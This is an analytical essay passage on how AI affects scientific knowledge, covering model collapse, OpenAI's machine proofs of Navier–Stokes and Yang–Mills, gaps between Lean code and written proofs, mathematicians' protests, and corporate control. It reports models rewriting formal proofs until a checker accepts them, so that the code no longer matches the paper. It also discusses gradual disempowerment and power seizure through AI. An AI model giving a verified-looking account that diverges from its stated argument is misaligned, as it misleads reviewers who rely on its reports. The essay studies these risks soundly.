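Whether errors can still be corrected depends heavily on what happens to the human training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors grew with each generation of models when model output replaced the human data, but soon levelled off when model output was added to the human data. *Position* (2025), a review of the debate, points out that the leading developers already hold large collections of human text. Earlier work summarized in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that adding fresh human data in every round also prevents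 collapse.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the share of model output shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% model output can stop a model improving. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, defines collapse as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition without getting steadily worse with each generation.

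Keeping human text makes a runaway decline unlikely, but it preserves old mistakes along with old knowledge. An archive from 2022 cannot contain any record of a side effect that doctors first noticed in 2026. If the doctors who write new articles get their beliefs from a model, new human text may repeat the same mistakes.

### What could break the loop

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, the error survives even though everyone keeps taking measurements forever. A user would eventually reach the truth if she averaged only her own measurements. She fails to because she combines them with a belief whose apparent support has grown much faster than her evidence.

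An experiment can therefore break the loop only if people weigh its result separately from what everyone already thinks. Medicine has procedures for this. Researchers in a clinical trial decide in advance what to count, then count the bleeds in each group whatever doctors expect. A systematic review includes each trial once, however many articles and chatbots have repeated its conclusion. These procedures work only while people keep collecting measurements. The evidence from AlphaFold is encouraging, because Hill and Stein found that scientists kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

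Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking as a force against lock-in, although they don't establish how strong it is. A fact-checker helps most by tracing a claim to its origin, because she may find that a hundred articles rely on one small trial.

Some training signals do not come from human opinion. Developers can reward a model for solving a mathematical problem or writing code that passes a test, and a computer can check a formal proof. In the formal model, learning from such checks instead of from users would lower λ₁ and weaken the echo. This is a strong safeguard for mathematics and much of programming, but the dose for kidney patients still has to be tested in a trial.

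No measurement can settle how much extra bleeding is acceptable to prevent one stroke. On questions like this, people find errors mainly because they disagree and have to defend their views. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared their ratings with those of the scoring models that developers use in training. The scoring models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could make a model favour one answer where people see several reasonable ones, and a panel that consulted it might never hear of the others.

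## Whether people control knowledge they do not understand

The first half of premise 4 is that people come to hold results they do not understand. The mathematics of 2026 is a good test of this claim, because a computer had checked some of the most important results before anyone could explain them. Mathematics should also be the field where people most easily keep control of machine-made knowledge, since a computer can check a formal proof. But in September 2026 some of the most honoured mathematicians protested that AI companies were producing answers without the understanding that used to come with them.

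### Answers, verification and understanding

A doctor reads on a screen that patients with bad kidneys should get half the usual dose of a blood thinner. She now has an answer, which may be true. If a trial has compared the two doses in such patients, she also has verification, meaning evidence that does not depend on who proposed the answer. She understands the answer once she knows why it holds: the kidneys remove much of the drug from the blood, so a full dose builds up when they work badly.

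A doctor who understands why a rule works can also judge cases the rule does not cover. She can expect trouble in a patient with healthy kidneys who takes another medicine that slows the kidneys down, even if no trial has included such patients. But her explanation still needs to be tested in a trial, because many treatments that should have worked did not. Verification and understanding are easy to confuse because a good mathematical proof provides both.

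### An oracle that gives no reasons

If an oracle could answer any question correctly but never gave a reason, its users would still control how they used the answers. For example, if it reported that a drug prevents forty strokes and causes ten serious bleeds in every thousand patients, a medical guideline panel would still decide whether the benefit justified the harm.

Users need to check even an oracle that is never wrong, because they can only find out that it is never wrong by asking it questions they can answer in some other way. They also have to check their own questions. A panel might ask whether a drug is "safe for older patients", get a true yes about people over sixty, and apply it to people of ninety. A bare yes gives the panel no hint of the mistake, whereas an explanation would probably include the ages.

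Mistakes also become harder to correct, because a true answer can go out of date. When patients start taking a new medicine alongside the drug, the panel needs to ask the AI again, and it will only think to do so if someone knows how the drug works. The panel could avoid this problem by asking about every patient every morning, but it would then be following the AI's instructions.

Lack of understanding most weakens users' power to direct research. They can ask anything they can think of, but many good research questions come from the reasons behind earlier answers. A mathematician who learned only that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true could remove it as an assumption from many theorems, but she would have no new method to try on the next problem. If she asked the oracle what to work on, the oracle would be setting the direction of her research.

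People can therefore control a single result without understanding it, but they need understanding to steer research for long. Unlike the oracle, real models make mistakes, so checking matters more, and they give reasons, which help if sound.

### Illusions of understanding

The oracle's users know that they do not understand its answers. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who use AI may not notice when they do not understand. Messeri and Crockett describe four roles that researchers hope AI will play. An "Oracle" would read the literature and suggest hypotheses. A "Surrogate" would stand in for data that are hard to collect, such as human participants' answers. A "Quant" would analyse data sets too large for people, and an "Arbiter" would judge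 papers and grant proposals.

Messeri and Crockett expect these uses to encourage three illusions, which could lead scientists to produce more research while understanding less. Scientists may think they understand something in depth because a model predicts or explains it well. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think a tool is objective when it reflects the views of the people who made it and supplied its data.

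This argument is conceptual and draws on earlier psychology, not on tests of scientists who use AI. It fits the misplaced confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants and the concentration of AI papers that Hao and colleagues found. The first illusion fits the mathematicians of 2026 less well, since many of them admitted that they could not follow the machine proofs. A fluent summary is probably more likely to create an illusion of understanding than a proof the reader cannot follow.

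### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity of an incompressible fluid, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* an outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

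The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow an outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the problem mean the versions without a force, which remain open.

Allowing a force does not make the problem easy, because the force *f* must stay smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. The other terms in the equation grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

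A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 700 years to read that much, so no one could read the full record of how the agents found the proof.

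People still directed the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. They also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group, then passed these on to the other groups.

The main strategy also came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had built singularities by layering infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the combined force was rough. The missing step was to make it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken that step for a related problem with the help of several AI models. They and OpenAI disagree about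 whether OpenAI benefited from their work.

The written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is 166 pages long and lists OpenAI as its only author. It begins with a physical description of the vortex and an outline of the argument that takes up about 18 pages, so it gives readers much more than the oracle's one-word answer.

OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. The Clay Institute would in any case wait until the proof had been in print for two years and mathematicians had generally accepted it, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*

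### What Lean checks

A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but a reader can search the code for these gaps and for extra axioms. If there are none and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows regardless of the author's honesty or skill, barring a bug in the checking program. Hardwig's chain of appeals then ends with a program that anyone can run, even if no person has the evidence in their head.

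Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author meant, so people have to compare the definitions and the theorem with the original question. For example, if a mistake in the definition of a property means that no flow has it, a theorem about all flows with that property is trivially true. The definitions and the theorem are usually much shorter than the proof, and someone can understand them without being able to follow the proof.

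Lean also does not check the paper that comes with the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the resulting valid proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

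Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One step in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorems in the Lean code are weaker because they need *m* + 5. In another step, which limits the effect of pressure, the code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's approval of the final theorem is no evidence for these steps as the paper states them, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

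Bastounis and colleagues blame the way models translate proofs. A model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, but Lean never compares the code with the paper, so a model that meets an error in the paper can write code that avoids it. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This rules out a perfect automatic translator but gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers. Models can also help to find the failures. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra what they suspected about the two steps, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, while they found checking by hand delicate and very slow.

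Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs, and at the end of October mathematicians were still trying to follow the written one. The theorem is therefore more certain than the paper's proof of it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the theorem, because people learn far more from a paper than from code.

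### The medallists' argument

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog, and more than 7,000 people had signed it within a week. The argument has five steps:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding. Solving problems is a means to it and a rough measure of it.
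2. Famous problems used to measure it well, because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them.
3. AI can now produce solutions directly. Companies treat the problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.
4. AI's ideas only become part of mathematics if willing mathematicians develop them. Mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which people do this and train their students.
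5. The push to solve problems as a benchmark therefore harms mathematics, even if every solution is correct.

Few mathematicians would reject the first step. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to William Thurston, a 1982 Fields medallist, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) had made the same point in June to introduce the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians about AI.

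The second step is mostly right as history, with exceptions. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians felt they had learned little from the proof. The third step is accurate about the rush, but OpenAI's outline and its account of the vortex suggest that a machine proof can also contain ideas worth learning.

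The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is a forecast. The mechanism is plausible and resembles the one in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, where shared knowledge is a by-product of work on individual cases. A student who struggles with a suitable problem likewise develops skills she would not get from reading the answer. But the medallists offer no evidence that this loss has begun, and three days after the announcement it was too early to expect any.

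They also do not claim that people have lost control to machines. They accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, and say the outcome will largely depend on "the humans in control of this new technology".

### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that the standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems they have never fully understood, so he sees a formally verified machine proof as one more tool to build on. Interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians,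 but the same is true of some human proofs, and the effort may force them to decide what is worth understanding.

Nguyen goes further and calls understanding a luxury. He argues that people live with many natural phenomena they do not understand, and that anyone who thinks mathematical truths exist independently of people should be glad to learn more of them. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he considers that itself a discovery. He compares the change to finding longitude at sea, which once took enormous effort but with satellite navigation now takes no expertise.

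The comparison with longitude is the weakest part of Nguyen's reply. Sailors no longer need to understand navigation, but engineers understand the satellites and clocks and can repair them. The medallists worry about results that nobody understands. His better example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which is thousands of pages long, and no one person can have absorbed all of it in detail.

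That proof shows that mathematicians can collectively establish a result that none of them fully understands. But each part had an author who understood it, and other specialists could question that author. In the early 1980s, experts announced that the classification was complete, then realized that one case lacked a full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 by adding a thousand or more pages. They could do so because specialists knew where the proof was weak. A machine proof in Lean has no such gaps in its logic, so it is better verified than the classification was in 1983, but when it appears, there may be no part of it that any person understands.

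People can make up the difference if they have the time and a reason to spend it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, thinks mathematicians have created too little incentive to do so. Universities count papers, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and he thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards. His criticism does not undermine the first four steps of their argument, but it means that even if the companies stopped, mathematicians would still have little incentive to explain the results they already have.

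Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. He had also declined to sign the Leiden Declaration after taking part in the workshop that produced it, although he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that this was not because of any concrete disagreement. According to *mathematics is not rational really*, an essay critical of him, Gowers has considered a future of machine mathematics very likely since 1999, though he is not particularly happy about it. If he is right about where mathematics is heading, changing how companies announce their results would only delay the problem, and mathematicians would do better to decide what they want to do once machines can prove most things.

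Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which teams would spend 40 hours using AI to solve open problems. Thousands of people signed a letter against it. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking, and they agreed that teams should instead use AI to look for new proofs that better explain old results. One of the organizers has been collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one by Walter Feit and John Thompson that fills a whole issue of a journal from 1963 and was an early step in the classification of finite simple groups.

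### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than a small community could digest quickly. They concerned 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI called them raw research data rather than polished papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

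About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. For those, a computer has checked the proof of a formal theorem, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem matches the claim. The Navier–Stokes case is also a reason not to assume that the written proof is correct. For the other 58%, readers have only the written argument.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and the other two relied on that one. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These corrections were quick compared with most retractions, and they show that people can still correct machine-made mathematics when they read it. But experts presumably started with the most famous problems, and an error in an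 obscure manuscript could go unnoticed for much longer.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* he expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had sent them, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

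Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the release, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people have begun to share with a machine the power to choose questions, which is the power that the oracle's users would lose first. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the model is or which problems are still hard.

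The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that a group of mathematicians advising on AI had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

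Nobody needs permission to work on an open problem, so the lack of a request is a weak objection. The association's argument about time is stronger, because a few specialists have to read everything in their field, and a company that can produce a manuscript in a few hours can decide how they spend the next year. Michael Douglas of Harvard disagreed with the association about the value of the results and said that the day of the release had begun a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

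### A proof that its reviewers do not fully understand

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe most of the fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that it made sense mathematically. Doing so is the first part of another Millennium Prize problem. The new proof does not address the second part, the "mass gap", which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

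OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while checking it. In their second statement on the *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and the formal theorem with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Lean code runs to around a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

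This is the clearest example so far of the first half of premise 4, and the committee still found a problem that Lean could not have found. Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They could do this without following the proof because they knew what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. Five people who understood neither the proof nor the question would have had to accept OpenAI's theorem as written.

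Experts still disagree about what the theorem means, and a proof checker cannot settle that dispute. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, denies that the proof solves half of the prize problem and calls the announcement a publicity stunt. It also rejects the claim that OpenAI's model had constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. The post objects that the construction has no Higgs field and so cannot have anything to do with the Standard Model. The committee had released this further material without endorsing it and had marked it as unassessed.

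The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone, but thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses a proof of the mass gap is still far off, because an AI would have no comparable human work to build on.

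## Who decides how knowledge is used

The five physicists were able to check the Yang–Mills proof because OpenAI chose to show it to them. The second half of premise 4 is about choices of this kind. Even when a result is sound and well understood, someone or something else may decide how people use it. Writers on AI often conflate two ways this could happen. People may adopt a system's advice without reviewing it, so that the system in effect decides, or the system's owners may decide for everyone else.

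### Losing a decision to software or to its owner

Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends a blood thinner and a dose for each patient. The advice is usually good and the doctors are busy, so after a year they approve nearly every recommendation within seconds. The company that sells the software isn't trying to steer them. But the doctors no longer weigh a patient's history of falls against her risk of a stroke, so the hospital has lost that decision to the software.

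At another hospital, the doctors read every recommendation and reject one in ten. They don't know that the company has a deal with a drug manufacturer and has set the software to hide a cheaper drug unless a doctor searches for it. These doctors have lost part of the decision to the company's managers.

An investigator could detect blind approval by giving doctors simulated cases with wrong recommendations and counting how many they approve. A high approval rate on real cases would be weak evidence of blind approval, because doctors should approve good recommendations. The careful doctors would pass the simulated test but still never see the cheaper drug. To find that problem, the investigator would need the company's contracts, a history of the software's settings and a list of the people who can change them.

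The remedies differ too. Doctors who approve advice blindly may need more time per patient, or a rule that they record their own choice before seeing the software's. Doctors whose software hides a drug need the right to inspect and change its settings, or a different supplier. A hospital that wrote its own software would no longer depend on the company, but its doctors might approve the advice just as blindly. The two losses can also combine. If doctors approve everything, any change the company makes to the settings reaches patients directly.

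### What owners decide

Critics of the owners start from the idea that AI is becoming epistemic infrastructure, part of the systems and institutions that a society uses to find, check and store knowledge. In *Maxwell's Ghosts*, Friedl (2026) asks what risks follow when companies organize "AI for science" along commercial lines, and what academic communities can do to protect their own resources. He begins with Robert Maxwell, the British businessman who made his fortune in academic publishing. A week after OpenAI announced its proof, Bowne-Anderson (2026) had already asked who controls scientific discovery in *Beyond Navier-Stokes*.

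Owners decide which problems get computing power. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Mint estimates that all the agents' output in that week-long effort would have cost $22.5 million at GPT-6 Astra rates. Navier–Stokes used 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, so its share would be just under $10 million, about ten times the $1 million prize for solving it. Few mathematics departments could spend that much on one problem.

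Owners also decide who may use the strongest models. Other mathematicians could not buy access to the unreleased model that solved Navier–Stokes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results OpenAI published in October came from about 4,000 problems, and that the model at least partly solved 372 of them. A mathematician whose problem was not among the 4,000 could not run the model on it herself.

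Sources and default settings attract less attention. OpenAI's agents read a stored copy of the internet, and whoever assembled it decided what it contained. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that OpenAI trains its models by default on what people enter in personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts, but not in business accounts. Personal users can switch this off, but the company's choice applies to any researcher who never opens the settings.

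Finally, owners decide when results appear. On 26 October, OpenAI released its model's work on two other famous problems but held back the Yang–Mills proof, Hindustan Times reports. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI formed this group, which it describes as independent. OpenAI's October release included estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The group can advise OpenAI but cannot make it publish the rest.

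A company also has commercial reasons to present its results favorably. The Next Web notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence of rapid progress. An earlier result had caused a dispute over credit. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's researchers had done their best to credit earlier work in their paper, but that the company's "big PR machine" cared less about accuracy. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

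The European think tank FEPS (2026) goes much further and warns of an "AI dictatorship" created by an alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states. The mathematics disputes do not support so large a prediction. But FEPS is right that this kind of loss would not require superintelligence, since the owners of AI systems could gain control over knowledge even if the systems followed instructions exactly.

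### Buckmaster and OpenAI

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof concerns what the owner of an AI system may learn from its customers. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, solved a version of the related Euler problem, which leaves out viscosity. Their version allows an outside force. For months they put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found the solution in mid-August and published it on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

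Buckmaster says that rumours were spreading, so he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that he and Alpöge would soon publish some results. On 6 September, OpenAI's staff told him that an internal model had shown that Navier–Stokes can break down under a smooth outside force. This alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He asked whether the model had used the pair's Codex sessions. By his account, the staff said that the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training.

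Buckmaster also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked him to drop Alpöge as an author and complained that Alpöge worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as a headline.

OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realized only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. Its agents had worked on all four versions of the problem, which would explain why some of them tried an outside force. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is for the version without a force. It acknowledges that the pair solved the forced version first, and says it offered them a joint announcement.

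But OpenAI also said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A draft still contains its mathematics after de-identification removes the author's name.

Three days later, OpenAI gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a firmer denial. The Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the denial and asks how the company could now be certain, and why it spoke only of Buckmaster's prompts from "the last two months". That period includes mid-August, when the pair solved the forced Euler problem, but not their drafts from earlier in the year.

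Little has been settled since. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the pair's private work had trained the model. In late November, Infobae still reported only the allegations and OpenAI's denial, and it put the allegation more strongly than Buckmaster, who had written that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. The similar approach is weak evidence of copying, because both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But the dates do not rule out copying, because OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, after the pair had finished checking their Euler proof.

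Outsiders cannot check for themselves how a provider uses their data. The blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026) explains that even a large customer, who may get activity logs and audit reports, cannot search the provider's own systems. The customer can only ask what happened to a session and decide whether to believe the answer.

Im (2026) argues in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that the law offers limited protection for ideas that researchers enter into AI models. Copyright protects the text of a draft but not the ideas in it. Trade secret law might protect the ideas, unless a court decides that the researcher gave up secrecy by entering them into a model. A company's terms of service may permit it to keep what users type. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading promises about privacy, but this doesn't help researchers if the company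 made none.

OpenAI had a large advantage even if its denial is entirely true. By its own account, a rumour was enough to start the project. A university department that heard the same rumour could not have put 10,000 agents to work on it. Buckmaster now keeps ideas he considers original out of AI tools, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He suspects that this may not be enough, because reviewers of his grant proposals may use a model to summarize them.

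### Publishers, funders and cheaper models

Others held such powers before the owners of AI. Publishers decide which papers appear and what readers pay for them, funders decide which questions get money, and search engines decide which sources people see first. A journal's reviewers read rivals' unpublished work and can delay it while they finish their own, and Buckmaster feared something similar from OpenAI. *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) describes how corporate funding was already shifting power over research questions away from public institutions.

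These powers mostly belonged to separate organizations, however. A publisher does not usually try to prove the theorems in the manuscripts it receives. Popular AI points out that an AI company can provide the tool a researcher uses to develop an idea, train a model on what she typed if its terms allow, and then use that model to compete with her. OpenAI also funded the October research, carried it out and published it in its own repository.

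Other researchers also worry about the concentration of control. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that effective institutions share control instead of leaving decisions to one person, and criticizes AI firms for spending so heavily on individual stars. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, fears that AI firms' growing influence over scientific institutions will increase inequality among researchers, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article.

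Falling prices are a better reply to the critics than the comparison with publishers. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which many graduate students could raise. Buckmaster and Alpöge used commercial products, and Buckmaster paid for his group's tools out of his research funds. Suppliers also compete. On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports.

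But a low cost helps only people who can use the model, and OpenAI had not released the one that produced the October results. Its main competitor in this case is another company with similar commercial interests. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, gives stronger protection. A university can run it on its own computers, where the maker cannot withdraw it, change its settings or see what researchers type. The university would still depend on the maker's choice of training data, and on someone else to train a better model. An open model also would not help the hospital whose doctors approve everything.

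### When institutions need people less

Owners might lose control too, without noticing, because competition could push them to hand one decision after another to AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, buy or protest, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work, these systems need people less, and people's objections carry less weight even if they keep their rights.

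Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have so far spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to lose the people who spread it. If AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, even if it harms people. Culture could also change too fast for people to notice what they were losing.

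A medical society that issues guidelines needs doctors to run trials, review evidence and teach. A doctor who thinks a guideline is wrong can therefore refuse to help, and if enough colleagues join her, the society has to listen. If models did the reviewing and teaching, the society could continue without these doctors. They could still object, but they would have less bargaining power.

Mathematicians tested this kind of leverage in 2026. According to Mint, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of the Caltech Mathathon after researchers at the university criticized the company. OpenAI also consulted the advisory group before the October release, so it evidently still wanted mathematicians' goodwill. The Association for Human Mathematics' call to stop working with OpenAI depends on the company needing that goodwill, and it will have less effect if OpenAI's models can improve without mathematicians'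 help.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion of the paper that this outcome is unlikely if developers can make AI systems that reliably do what their users intend. People could then ask their own systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them keep it. He was more worried that a small group of people would use AI to seize power, which would be a loss of control to owners. Kulveit replied that even powerful people have less individual control today than Greenblatt assumed. He argued that the head of a company mostly does what the company needs to survive, and that a loyal assistant does not change that.

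The reply is partly convincing when applied to knowledge. A doctor's loyal assistant could tell her that the panel no longer listens to doctors, but it could not make the panel need her. Still, the paper's argument depends on the premise that institutions treat people well or badly largely according to how much they need them, and nobody has measured how true this is. Governments also spend money on people who will never work again, because of law, habit and sympathy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote and that workers expect to become pensioners, but then the need for labour is only one source of influence.

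The events at OpenAI fit loss to owners better than loss to systems, because the company's staff directed the work and decided what to publish. Competition clearly influenced them, since a rumour about a rival's success started the effort, but such influence is common in science and does not mean that nobody was in charge.

### When a loss becomes hard to reverse

A hospital can abandon software it dislikes as long as its staff can work without it or switch to something else. A partial loss of control therefore becomes hard to reverse when people lose such means of recovery, some of which can be counted.

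One sign that people have lost control of knowledge production is that no experts are left who can work without a model. A count of these experts should include their ages, because a profession could stop training them and still have plenty for twenty years. A hospital could test itself by switching its software off for a day each month and recording what goes wrong. Mathematics still had such experts in November 2026, when five physicists recognized that OpenAI's formal version of the Yang–Mills theorem was too weak. Buckmaster told CNBC that the October release had wiped out whole research programmes and destroyed the careers of young mathematicians. He gave no figures, but the number of doctoral students entering the affected fields over the next few years will be a good test.

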